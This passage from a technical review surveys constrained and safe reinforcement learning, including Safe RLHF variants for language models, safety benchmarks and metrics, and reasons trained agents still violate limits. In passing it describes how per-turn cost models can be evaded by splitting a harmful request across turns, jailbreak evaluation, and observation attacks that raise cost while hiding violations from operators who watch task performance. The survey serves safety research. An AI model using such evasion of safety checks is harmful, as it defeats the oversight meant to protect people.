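Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, instead train their cost model only on labels. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat to output a score from 0 to 1, using 2,500 prompts and responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe. They argue that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts too strongly to alarming words. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response suggests calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scores this 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while theirs scores it 0.05.

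They also argue that comparisons outweigh labels, because six responses to a prompt produce 15 comparisons but only six labels. This seems wrong for the loss that Dai and colleagues published, because every comparison in it includes both responses' labels. The evidence about wording is stronger. On XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts with alarming words, the new cost model scored 0.91 on Safe RLHF's responses, compared with 0.07 for the old one and 0.89 for human judgements.

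However, Pandit and colleagues found that the old cost model rated only 9.4% of 1,000 responses from Safe RLHF as safe, while Peng and colleagues had found that it rated 91% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe. The two teams used different prompts, and they may also have applied the model differently.

The second change is to replace the multiplier with a fixed weight on any excess over the limit:

maximise E[R] − λ max(0, E[C] − d).

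An optimal policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is large enough. With rewards between 0 and 10, a λ of 100 keeps the excess to 0.1 or less. But the theorem assumes perfect optimisation, and Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by experiment instead of using the formula.

The penalty applies to average cost, so it is zero in the example where the average is −0.4. The new cost model helps more with this problem because its scores range from 0 to 1, so no response can have a negative score that offsets a harmful response's score. If the average score is at most 0.05, no more than 10% of responses can score above 0.5.

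In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, Certifiable Safe RLHF had a win rate against Safe RLHF of 54% for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, counting each tie as half a win. Its win rates against SACPO were 60% and 52%. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's training, it gave 106 safe responses, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. Certifiable Safe RLHF's own cost model classified these responses as safe or unsafe, so the human comparisons are better evidence, and they show a much smaller advantage.

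### Making the final model stable

With an ordinary multiplier, training can end while the model is still oscillating around its constraint limit. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, apply the optimistic updates described earlier to language models. They prove that the policy and multiplier converge to the solution at a geometric rate if the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. For a neural network, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution.

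The size of that neighbourhood depends partly on p_min, a lower bound on the probability of every possible response. This bound is tiny for text because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), at least one 100-token response must have a probability below 10^−450. So the theorem is probably of little use for judging how close a real model gets.

The experiment used Alpaca-7B, the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, and about 27,000 training prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The optimistic version scored better on both helpfulness and safety than the standard multiplier method, which was the only baseline. But Li and colleagues deliberately chose step sizes that would make the standard method unstable. Their policy learning rate was about five times that of Dai and colleagues, and their multiplier step size was at least 12 times as large. The result shows that optimistic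 updates can tolerate large step sizes, but it doesn't show that they improve on a well-tuned run of the standard method.

### Applying the constraint without retraining

Retraining a model every time the safety limit changes takes a lot of compute. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the constraint when the model responds. In the version that worked best, the model writes N responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest R − λC, using the paper's method, LARA, to choose λ.

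It starts from the exact solution to the constrained problem with a KL penalty, which reweights the reference model's responses:

π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp((R(x, y) − λC(x, y))/β).

Average cost under this policy never rises as λ increases, so a binary search on a small set of prompts can find the λ that just meets the limit. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give a full answer, with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, or a refusal, with a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. With β = 1 and λ = 0, the policy gives the full answer 88% of the time, for an average cost of 0.76. To meet a limit of −0.5, this share must fall to 25%, which requires λ = 1.55.

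Picking the best of N responses doesn't follow the formula exactly, though. With λ = 1.55, the refusal always scores higher, so a system that samples ten responses will refuse unless all ten are full answers, which happens about once in 1,000 prompts. The mismatch is probably smaller when responses vary more. On test prompts from BeaverTails, another dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm, the calibrated λ brought average cost close to the limit for both Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B.

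Chittepu and colleagues compared the methods on 1,024 prompts, using separate reward and cost models for evaluation. With Llama and λ = 0.6, LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO, which retrains the model directly on preferences, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. When GPT-4o-mini rated the responses, changing λ from 0 to 2 made almost no difference. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o-mini tending to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into one judgement of quality, and its two ratings were correlated at 0.73. That is plausible, but the ratings would also stay flat if a lower learned cost didn't correspond to much less harm.

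### Staying within the limit during training

Safe exploration can matter even for a chatbot, whose responses in training nobody has to act on, because developers sometimes inspect or deploy intermediate models and people have to read the responses to give feedback. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, require every policy that runs during training to meet the safety limit on average. This includes the slightly altered policies that their algorithm runs to test which changes people prefer.

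With a single constraint, they maximise

J(π) + η ln(margin),

where the margin is the distance to the safety limit and η is a small positive weight. The logarithm falls steeply as the margin approaches zero, which pushes the policy away from the limit. The algorithm estimates the margin from yes-or-no safety judgements, takes a pessimistic value, and keeps each step small enough to use up at most half of it. If the starting model meets the limit with room to spare, every policy stays within it with high probability. Alpaca-7B wouldn't qualify under a limit of zero, since Peng and colleagues measured its average cost at 6.24.

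The language-model experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. In three runs, no policy exceeded the limit, and the helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74. A baseline that uses multipliers reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its successive policies exceeded the limit.

To make this feasible, Chen and colleagues trained only eight parameters and used the Safe RLHF reward and cost models to simulate the human judges. At their settings, 300 updates would take about 157 million judgements. One term in their bound on the number of judgements grows with the fifth power of the number of trainable parameters, so doubling the parameters multiplies that term by 32. The experiment is a useful demonstration, but the method is far from practical for training a chatbot on real human feedback.

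### What the guarantees cover

The guarantees for these methods apply to a cost model's output on a particular distribution of prompts. They extend to real harm only if the cost model measures harm accurately and the prompts represent those the language model receives in use.

An unchanged model can still break its safety limit after release if the prompts change. In the earlier example, 10% of prompts led to harmful responses. If that share rises to 20%, the average cost goes from −0.4 to +0.2, which is over the limit. This could easily happen, because people who want harmful responses will repeat and share the prompts that work. The HC-RLHF researchers acknowledge that their guarantee assumes the same distribution of prompts in training and in use.

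The cost model can also be wrong. The one that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds matched the human safety labels on about 86% of test responses. Training can make such errors matter more, because it favours responses that score well even when the score is wrong. Peng and colleagues had to scale their reward and cost terms carefully, partly to keep the model from producing meaningless text that scored well.

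A developer can allow for some error by training against the worst case. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method for finding a policy that does well under the worst objective in a set of plausible ones. If the cost model might underestimate every response's cost by up to 1, the worst-case average in the example is +0.6, which exceeds a limit of zero. But a developer who doesn't know about a type of harm is unlikely to include it in the set.

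Harm can also build up over a conversation, but Dai and colleagues note that Safe RLHF handles only single exchanges. A user could ask for a dangerous procedure one innocent-looking step at a time, and every response could have a negative cost, which marks it as harmless. The total would be negative too, so the cost model would have to score the conversation as a whole.

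## Measuring whether a trained agent is safe

Most proofs behind these methods assume exact gradients, perfect filters or accurate cost models. Real training runs have none of these, so a designer has to test whether the trained agent stays within its limit.

### What to report

Ray and colleagues recommend three figures for each training run. The average return and average total cost per episode, measured at the end of training, describe the final policy. The cost rate, the total cost incurred in training divided by the number of steps, describes training as a whole. With 1,000-step episodes and a cost limit of 25 per episode, a cost rate of 0.025 means the average training episode just met the limit. They rank every agent that exceeds the limit below every agent that meets it, regardless of reward.

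They acknowledge that the cost rate can't distinguish a steady run from an unstable one. Suppose one run has a cost of 25 in every episode, and another has a cost of 0 for half of training and 50 for the other half. Both have a cost rate of 0.025. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, therefore count only the excess over the limit:

cumulative violation = average over training of max(0, J_c − d) / d.

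This is 0 for the steady run and 0.5 for the other. The measure also captures violations that final scores miss. In a test where a simulated humanoid had to stay below a speed limit, three of four methods exceeded the cost limit during training, although all four met it at the end.

Results also vary with the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the agent's exploration. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods with 20 seeds each and calculated how uncertain the final scores would have been with fewer. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks the first three runs happened to give similar scores, so the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, and a researcher who stopped at three would have underestimated how much the results vary.

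A training run is usually plotted as a curve of average cost, which can hide rare disasters. Suppose a policy has a cost of 10 in 99 episodes out of 100, and a cost of 1,000 in the other because the robot gets stuck in a hazard. The average is 19.9, which meets a limit of 25. If each point on the curve averages 30 episodes, about three-quarters of the points contain no disaster and show a cost of 10. Most of the others contain one disaster and show 43, but smoothing the curve and averaging it over seeds flattens these spikes into a line near 20.

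A brief disaster is even easier to miss in the average cost. If a fatal crash has a cost of 1 and happens in one episode in 100, it adds only 0.01 to the average. A useful report therefore also gives the share of episodes over the limit, the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes, and a separate count of any event that must never happen.

### Counting consecutive unsafe steps

Total cost also ignores how violations are spread over time. A car that comes too close to another vehicle for ten separate tenths of a second has the same cost as one that stays too close for a full second. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure that separates the two, called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC):

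1. Choose a part of training, such as the first third.
2. In each episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the episode's length.
3. Keep the highest value from each batch of episodes.
4. Average the worst 10% of these values.

If the longest runs in a batch of three 50-step episodes are 2, 3 and 10 steps, the batch scores 0.2.

They tested EMCC on a task in which an agent tries to get close to the centre of a forbidden circle without entering it. On the hardest version, CPO and WCSAC (a form of SAC that limits the CVaR of cost) had the same cost rate, 0.11. But in the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. In its worst batches, WCSAC therefore spent half an episode inside the circle without a break.

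EMCC also helps when episodes can end early. In a hopping task, TRPO with a multiplier had a lower cost per episode early in training than a version of SAC, but only because its episodes were much shorter. TRPO's EMCC was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76 for SAC.

A low EMCC doesn't make a policy safe, though. On the circle task, TRPO with a multiplier had the lowest EMCC late in training because it had learned to cross the forbidden area by the shortest route, but its final cost was 9, above the limit of 5. WCSAC had a much worse EMCC but ended with an average cost of 0.01, while CPO ended at 8.28. EMCC also depends on batch size, since the worst of ten episodes is usually worse than a single one. CPO used ten episodes per batch and WCSAC used one, so the comparison probably understates CPO's advantage during training. Eckel and colleagues used only three seeds.

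### Safety Gym and the case against CPO

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym so researchers could compare methods on the same tasks. It combines three robots (a point, a car and a four-legged robot), three jobs (reaching a place, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two obstacle densities, which gives 18 environments. Nine more have no constraints, so researchers can check whether an agent can learn the job at all. The layout changes at random in every episode.

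A robot incurs a cost of 1 at each step in which it does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone, hitting a pillar, pressing the wrong button or touching a moving object. The experiments set a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, so a robot could be unsafe 2.5% of the time. These are averages over the 18 environments, as a share of the figures for PPO without constraints:

| Method | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost rate |
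|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

This was surprising in 2019 because CPO had done better than a multiplier method in its original paper. In Safety Gym, CPO removed only about 40% of the excess cost, and with the four-legged robot it exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO, which ignored cost. Ray and colleagues blame CPO's approximations. They had also left out the learned predictor of unsafe states that gave the original version a safety margin.

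The multiplier methods' safety came with much lower returns. With the four-legged robot, PPO with a multiplier earned essentially no return. Ray and colleagues tuned each method by hand and ran three seeds, and they warn that better tuning could improve any of the methods. I think the result is good evidence that CPO's practical version can't be relied on to stay within its limit, but weak evidence about which method is best.

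### What newer benchmarks found

Safety-Gymnasium extends Safety Gym with more robots and tasks, and researchers often use it with OmniSafe, a library of ready-made algorithms. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* gives average costs on 14 of the tasks, again with a limit of 25. Six tasks impose a speed limit on a moving robot, and eight require a robot to navigate around hazards. Counting the tasks on which each method's average cost was within the limit gives:

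| Method | Speed tasks (of 6) | Navigation tasks (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6 | 0 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 5 | 3 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 5 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 5 | 1 |
| P3O | 4 | 0 |
| PPO with Sauté | 6 | 6 |
| PPO with early termination | 6 | 8 |

P3O is a version of PPO that adds a penalty only when cost exceeds the limit. CPO still fails at navigation, but the multiplier methods no longer look reliable either. Some failures were narrow, such as one with an average cost of 25.1. Some passes were also unconvincing because the cost varied so much. On one car task, PPO with a multiplier passed with an average cost of 21.7, but the standard deviation was 32.1.

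The best two rows are less impressive than they look. Early termination stops an episode when its cost reaches the limit, so the agent can't exceed it. On five of the navigation tasks the average cost was exactly the limit of 25, with no variation, which means the agent reached the limit in every episode. A real car on a motorway can't safely stop the moment it reaches a cost limit. Sauté earned a negative return on all four button-pressing tasks, so its costs were low partly because it failed at the tasks.

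*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) set a harder target of zero cost on 72 tasks, some with drones and robot arms. CPO, its successor PCPO and the multiplier methods all struggled to reach it. In a closer comparison on four tasks, multiplier methods had the lowest costs, followed by CPO-type methods and then safety layers. Elsewhere, however, the paper reports that safety layers reduced cost more than the other methods. The difference is probably due to the type of robot. The linear safety layer worked well on a drone and a three-jointed arm, but failed on a four-legged robot, where the effect of an action on cost is far from linear.

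*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on nine problems from operations research instead of robotics, such as scheduling power stations, managing stock and blending fuels. It measures violations such as overloading a transmission line or missing a compressor's maintenance. An exact solver can find the best plan that breaks no constraint, so researchers can measure how far each agent falls short of that plan, which they usually can't do in robotics.

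Ramanujam and colleagues tested each agent on only ten episodes and counted a problem as solved if the agent's reward was within 35% of the optimum and its cost was below 25. At least one method solved the inventory, maintenance, power-station and battery problems. None solved fuel blending or two factory-scheduling problems. In these, a tiny change to an action can make a plan impossible, for instance by assigning a job to a machine that is already busy, so the methods' gradients are unreliable. TRPO with a multiplier met the cost limit in five environments, more than any other method. CPO met it in four, and SAC with a PID-controlled multiplier in only one.

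The most recent large comparison is CRAX, from 2026. Tomilin and colleagues tested seven safe methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten seeds and 128 test episodes:

| Method | Share of tasks within the limit | Highest return within the limit (of 24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 |
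| CRPO | 58% | 3 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 50% | 1 |
| PPO with Sauté | 25% | 1 |
| PPO, unconstrained | 12% | 2 |

As in 2019, the plain multiplier is the safest method, but P3O and FOCOPS now earn the highest return within the limit far more often. This comparison didn't include CPO. The rankings also vary a lot between benchmarks. In OmniSafe's results, Sauté met most of the navigation limits and P3O met none, but P3O did much better than Sauté in this comparison.

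Tuning accounts for some of this. When Tomilin and colleagues reduced how far PPO may change the policy in one update on a pushing task, the returns of three methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, overtaking FOCOPS. In one set of tests in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), raising the multiplier's step size from 0.01 to 0.15 cut a baseline's return from 0.607 to zero. Beating a badly tuned multiplier is therefore weak evidence that a new method is better.

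### How many safe episodes are enough?

If a policy has a probability p of a violation in each episode, the chance of n independent episodes without one is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which for small p means n ≥ 3/p, approximately.

The 3 comes from ln 20, which is 2.996. The table shows what a perfect record of each length can establish:

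| Episodes without a violation | Highest violation rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

If one violation occurs during testing, the tester would need about 4,700 episodes instead of 3,000 to support a claim that the violation rate is below 1 in 1,000.

If a car's journeys last 20 minutes each, three million of them would take a million hours, or about 114 years of non-stop driving. Testing in simulation is much faster. CRAX can simulate about a million steps per second on some tasks, so three million 1,000-step episodes would take about 50 minutes.

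The calculation assumes that the policy doesn't change during the test and that the test conditions match the conditions in which the agent will be used. Three thousand safe journeys on dry roads don't show that a car is safe on ice. The result applies only to the policy tested, not to the algorithm that produced it. If ten training runs all produce safe policies, up to 26% of future runs could still produce an unsafe policy.

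### Searching for failures and proving their absence

Random tests are an inefficient way to find rare failures. Suppose a car crashes only when the road is wet and an oncoming driver swerves at a particular moment. This combination might occur in one of a million random journeys, but an adversarial tester who controls the weather and the other driver can search for it directly.

GUARD includes a simple version of such a test, with hazards called ghosts that move towards the robot. Replacing fixed hazards with ghosts raised the cost of an unconstrained agent for every type of robot. Zhao and colleagues report that most safe methods coped well with ghosts. However, they measured each method's cost relative to the unconstrained agent's, which had risen, so the safe methods could have committed more violations too.

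An adversarial test that finds a crash proves that the agent can fail, but doesn't measure how often it will. If the test finds nothing, the search may have been poor. For example, a learned opponent may have missed the best attack.

Formal verification can rule out failures across a range of situations at once. For example, if a distance sensor may be wrong by up to 10 cm, software can bound the braking commands the network could give for any reading in that range. If even the weakest command stops the car in time, no sensor error within that range can cause a crash. No number of test drives can prove this, but the proof holds only if the model of the car and its sensors is right.

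*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) combines verification with 500 trials on a real wheeled robot. The robot reached its goal in 90.0% of these trials, compared with 98.3% in simulation, but its safety rate was almost the same, at 99.2% in the real trials and 99.1% in simulation. A rate of 99.2% would mean four unsafe trials in 500, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. A policy that has gone through verification therefore still needs physical testing.

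### From simulated scores to real machines

Benchmarks are most useful for rejecting methods. An agent that can't stay within its cost limit in a small simulated arena is unlikely to do so on a road. Success in the arena is much weaker evidence of safety on a road, partly because the simulator signals exactly when the agent incurs a cost and usually provides convenient sensor readings. When Tomilin and colleagues gave agents camera images instead, no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks, and the cost limit became harder to meet on the other three.

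The limits are fairly arbitrary too. The cost limit of 25 from Safety Gym is now also used for running robots and power grids, where a unit of cost means something quite different. Unconstrained PPO meets this limit on two of the easiest CRAX tasks, so a method can pass there without learning anything about safety.

Few studies directly compare simulated and physical tests, but *MANIGUARD* (2026) does so for a robot arm. It tested three policies in matched simulated and physical scenes, with 30 trials of each combination. The policies had learned through supervised fine-tuning rather than constrained reinforcement learning, but the problem of predicting real violations is the same.

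Simulated and physical success rates correlated at 0.91, but violation rates correlated at only 0.09. Chance probably explains part of the weak correlation for violations, because with 30 trials a true violation rate of 10% can easily appear as 3% or 17%. Still, the weak correlation is a serious problem for anyone trying to establish a violation rate of 1 in a million by running three million simulated episodes. The simulator was better at predicting what would go wrong than how often. For example, one policy knocked over an object before opening a drawer, both in simulation and on the real arm.

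## Why agents trained with safety constraints still violate them

When an agent violates constraints in testing, the designer has to identify the cause before changing anything, because a remedy for one cause can make another worse. Extra caution helps an agent that underestimates danger, but it does nothing for one whose cost function omits the danger, and it makes an agent that is already too cautious to do its task perform even worse. Violations can persist even without the problems covered in earlier sections: oscillating multipliers, averages that hide rare harm, filters with wrong models and tests too short to reveal rare failures.

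### The safety paradox

An agent learns what is dangerous from violations, so as its policy gets safer, it collects less data about danger and its estimate of danger gets worse, which leads to new violations. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) calls this the safety paradox. Rewards don't have this problem, because an agent that gets better at earning reward also collects more examples of it. The typical sign of the paradox is a cost curve that falls almost to zero but still spikes late in training.

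They measure the danger of a state s by

F(s) = E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps until the first violation. F is 1 if s already violates the constraint and 0 if no violation will ever follow. With γ = 0.97, a violation 10 steps away gives 0.74 and one 100 steps away gives 0.05. A safety critic learns essentially the same quantity.

Suppose the agent estimates F(s) by running K trajectories from s and averaging γ^N. The expected relative error is then at most

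|ln γ| σ/√K + (ln γ)² σ²/γ^μ,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of N. In words, the bound grows as violations get further away and as their timing gets harder to predict.

Yang and colleagues also prove that σ² grows, or at least doesn't shrink, as the policy gets safer, meaning less likely to move closer to a violation at the next step. They assume that:

- μ and σ² are finite wherever a violation will eventually happen
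- there is a continuous measure of distance to a violation, which changes by a limited amount per step
- far from a violation, the time it takes to get slightly closer is only weakly correlated with the time the rest of the way takes.

The result covers only states from which both policies will eventually violate the constraint, and where each policy has at least a 50% chance of moving closer to a violation at every step.

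Suppose an agent starts ten steps from a hazard and moves one step closer with probability p, or one step further away. If p is 0.9, it reaches the hazard after 12.5 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. If p is 0.6, the average is 50 steps and the standard deviation is 35. (The paper's formula for this example gives a variance ten times larger, which seems to be a mistake, but the variance rises either way.) With γ = 0.97 and 100 trajectories, lowering p from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the error bound from about 2% to about 520%. The bound is very loose. A direct calculation gives typical errors of 0.8% and 6%, which is still about an eightfold increase.

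The theorem doesn't cover policies that usually move away from hazards, which are the kind designers want, so the case for the paradox depends mostly on experiments.

### Collecting violations on purpose

The proposed remedy, feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI), trains a second policy to seek out violations in simulation:

1. The main policy acts, and the algorithm stores the results.
2. If more than 95% of recent states look feasible, the second policy collects half of the data.
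3. The algorithm reweights each policy's records before using them to train the other.
4. Where estimated danger is at most 0.1, the main policy learns to increase return. Elsewhere it learns to reduce danger.
5. The second policy learns to increase danger while staying close to the main policy.

To reweight a record, FDPI divides the main policy's probability of each action so far by the second policy's, then multiplies these ratios together. If the main policy were half as likely as the second to take each action, a record from step 20 would have a weight of about one in a million and would barely affect training. FDPI therefore limits the KL divergence between the two policies.

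The experiments covered 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of zero and five training runs each. The baseline, which had no second policy, was a version of feasible policy iteration, a method that Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) had shown in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* to reach zero violations on tasks with few state variables. Violating samples made up less than 1% of the baseline's stored data in nearly all tasks. Adding the second policy increased their number about tenfold in most tasks, with the same total amount of data. On four tasks, the researchers compared estimated danger with true danger in 100,000 states, and FDPI's errors were clustered much more tightly around zero than the baseline's.

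FDPI averaged the fewest unsafe steps per episode of the nine methods tested and had almost the highest return. When a simple robot had to reach goals, the second policy cut unsafe steps from 0.61 per episode to 0.09, while return fell by less than 3%. SAC with a multiplier had equally few unsafe steps, but its return was 43% lower than FDPI's. On a pushing task, unsafe steps fell from 0.78 per episode to 0.44, but this difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

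More violations in the training data don't always help. Average cost over eight tasks was 0.3% of unconstrained PPO's when the second policy started collecting data once 95% of states looked feasible, but 2% when it started at 50%. Reweighting probably can't fully correct for such different data.

This remedy is unsuitable for learning on real machines because the second policy deliberately drives into hazards. It is meant for agents that finish training in a simulator before release. A car that keeps learning on the road still faces the paradox, since the better it drives, the fewer near misses it has to learn from. Its designers could keep old records of violations or run the second policy inside a learned model, but the old records come from a different policy, and the model may be wrong about crashes it has no data on.

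### Critics that underestimate cost

Noise in a critic's estimates also leads to underestimates of future cost. Suppose ten actions all have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. An agent minimizing cost picks the action with the lowest estimate, which averages about 6.9. The critic then uses this figure to estimate the cost of earlier states, so the error spreads.

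*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared critics' cost estimates with the true cost, averaged over 1,000 episodes. The critics in both CPO and the PID multiplier method consistently underestimated cost during training. Any designer with a simulator can run the same check.

To reduce violations, MICE stores recent unsafe states and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. The weight on this extra cost rises when the critic's cost estimates are too low and falls when they are too high. MICE significantly reduced violations and kept returns comparable to those of other methods. However, its memory holds only unsafe states that the previous policy visited, so it probably contains fewer examples as the policy gets safer.

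### Constraints that leave out a danger

Better estimates don't help if the constraint itself is wrong. Suppose the car's cost function counts every step spent within two metres of another vehicle, but the designer forgot about cyclists. The car can then pass within 30 centimetres of a cyclist without adding to the recorded cost. An incident during a period of zero recorded cost is a sign that the constraint is incomplete. To find such incidents, the designer has to look outside the cost data, for example at damage reports or a random sample of journeys.

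A constraint can also become wrong over time. For example, a minimum distance from a wall that is safe with new brakes is too short once the brakes wear.

Safety rules can wrongly classify unsafe states as safe. Ro, Lüttgen and Wolter call these "hidden unsafe states" in *Reinforcement Learning With Imperfect Safety Constraints* (2022). They added a safety estimator that learns from the outputs of an imperfect safety monitor and blocks actions it classifies as unsafe. On a simulated pendulum, the estimator reduced violations by 37%, and the agent learned faster because it had fewer violations early in training.

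This is modest evidence from one simple task. Ro and colleagues left open how to ensure the estimator covers every truly unsafe state and how to use its results to correct the monitor. Because the estimator learns from the monitor, it probably can't detect a type of harm that the monitor never flags.

Low and Kumar point out that writing a constraint by hand requires the designer to anticipate every unsafe behaviour, so later work mostly learns the constraint from people. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) reports that a cost function learned from judgements of whole trajectories worked nearly as well as the true one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns both the cost function and the cost limit from preferences.

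If the rule is right but the machine has changed, the agent can try to estimate the change. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) gives the cost critic a learned summary of physical parameters that the agent can't observe directly. In the worn-brakes example, the hidden parameter would be the maximum deceleration.

### Small errors in what the agent observes

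A policy can violate even a complete constraint if its sensors are slightly wrong. Suppose a car receives more reward for driving faster but incurs a cost of 1 for every step above 50 km/h. If the limit on total cost is zero, the best policy drives at exactly 50 km/h. If the speedometer reads 1 km/h too low, the car drives at 51 km/h and incurs a cost at every step.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, prove a general version of this. They call a problem "tempting" if some unsafe policy earns more reward than the best safe one. If the agent may mix policies, the best safe policy in a tempting problem has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit, so it has no margin for error.

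To find the worst case, the experiments altered each of the agent's observations by a small, bounded amount. One attack chose the alteration that would lead the policy to the most costly action, and another chose the one that would lead to the most rewarding action. In a tempting problem, any alteration that raises the return above the best safe policy's also makes the agent violate the constraint. Targeting reward often raised cost more than targeting cost did. It also raised the return in four of six tasks, so an operator who monitored only task performance would not notice the violations.

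The policies came from PPO with a PID multiplier. The robots had to run fast between two boundaries without exceeding a speed limit, or run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. Liu and colleagues then retrained the policies on observations altered to raise cost. The table gives average costs per episode when the alterations target reward, which these retrained policies hadn't met in training:

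| Task | Original policy, accurate observations | Original policy, altered observations | Retrained policy, altered observations | Retrained policy's change in return, accurate observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 0.2 | 184.1 | 0.0 | −10% |
| Drone, running | 0.0 | 78.8 | 13.5 | −24% |
| Four-legged robot, running | 1.3 | 120.7 | 5.3 | −12% |
| Car, circle | 1.3 | 89.2 | 9.0 | −40% |
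| Drone, circle | 4.6 | 20.0 | 11.2 | −56% |
| Four-legged robot, circle | 4.5 | 80.6 | 9.0 | −35% |

Retraining helped a lot, but it greatly reduced return. Training with random sensor noise helped much less. On the car's running task, a policy trained that way still had a cost of 183.9.

These are worst-case errors, chosen with knowledge of the policy. Random errors of the same size raised costs much less in most tasks. The harm also depends on how abruptly the policy reacts to its observations. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the maximum cost is 1 per step, and the policy's action probabilities change with the observation at a rate of at most L. Then one observation error of size ε adds at most about 200Lε to expected cost.

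*TCRL* (2026) extends adversarial training to errors that are linked from one step to the next, such as those a drifting sensor might produce. No defence seems reliable everywhere. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) found that adversarial training protected inconsistently, while penalising the policy for reacting to small changes reduced the harm. Liu and colleagues found nearly the reverse. A sensible first step is to leave a margin, for example by training the car with a limit of 48 km/h.

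### Situations unlike the training data

An agent with accurate sensors can still violate its constraints in situations unlike any it has met before, because its learned model still makes predictions there and can be wrong with high confidence. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car whose training data contained no cases of entering a hazard. When the model predicted a path into the hazard, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere on the map. A safety filter that relied on this model could therefore approve driving into the hazard.

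Their filter, UNISafe, treats unfamiliarity as a type of failure. Several networks predict the next state, and the filter measures how much they disagree, u, leaving out randomness that they all expect. The safety margin is then

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where ℓ(z) is negative if state z looks like a known failure, κ is a positive scaling factor and ε is the highest acceptable disagreement. The filter uses this margin in the same kind of recursion as the reachability value, so it steers away from unfamiliar situations before reaching them.

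To set ε, the researchers used conformal prediction, which picks a threshold from held-out recordings so that only a chosen share of familiar trajectories trigger a false alarm. This doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar trajectories. On the car task, raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

In a harder simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions:

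| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, counting ordinary randomness as unfamiliar | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate but still failed in a fifth of episodes. The last row shows that the arm often didn't finish when unfamiliarity wasn't separated from ordinary randomness.

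Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga. When they replayed 50 recorded sequences of actions that had toppled the tower, it collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the filter for known failures. They acknowledge that the filter as a whole has no safety guarantee, and that it assumes a familiar, safe starting state and no unknown disturbances. The networks could also agree on a wrong prediction.

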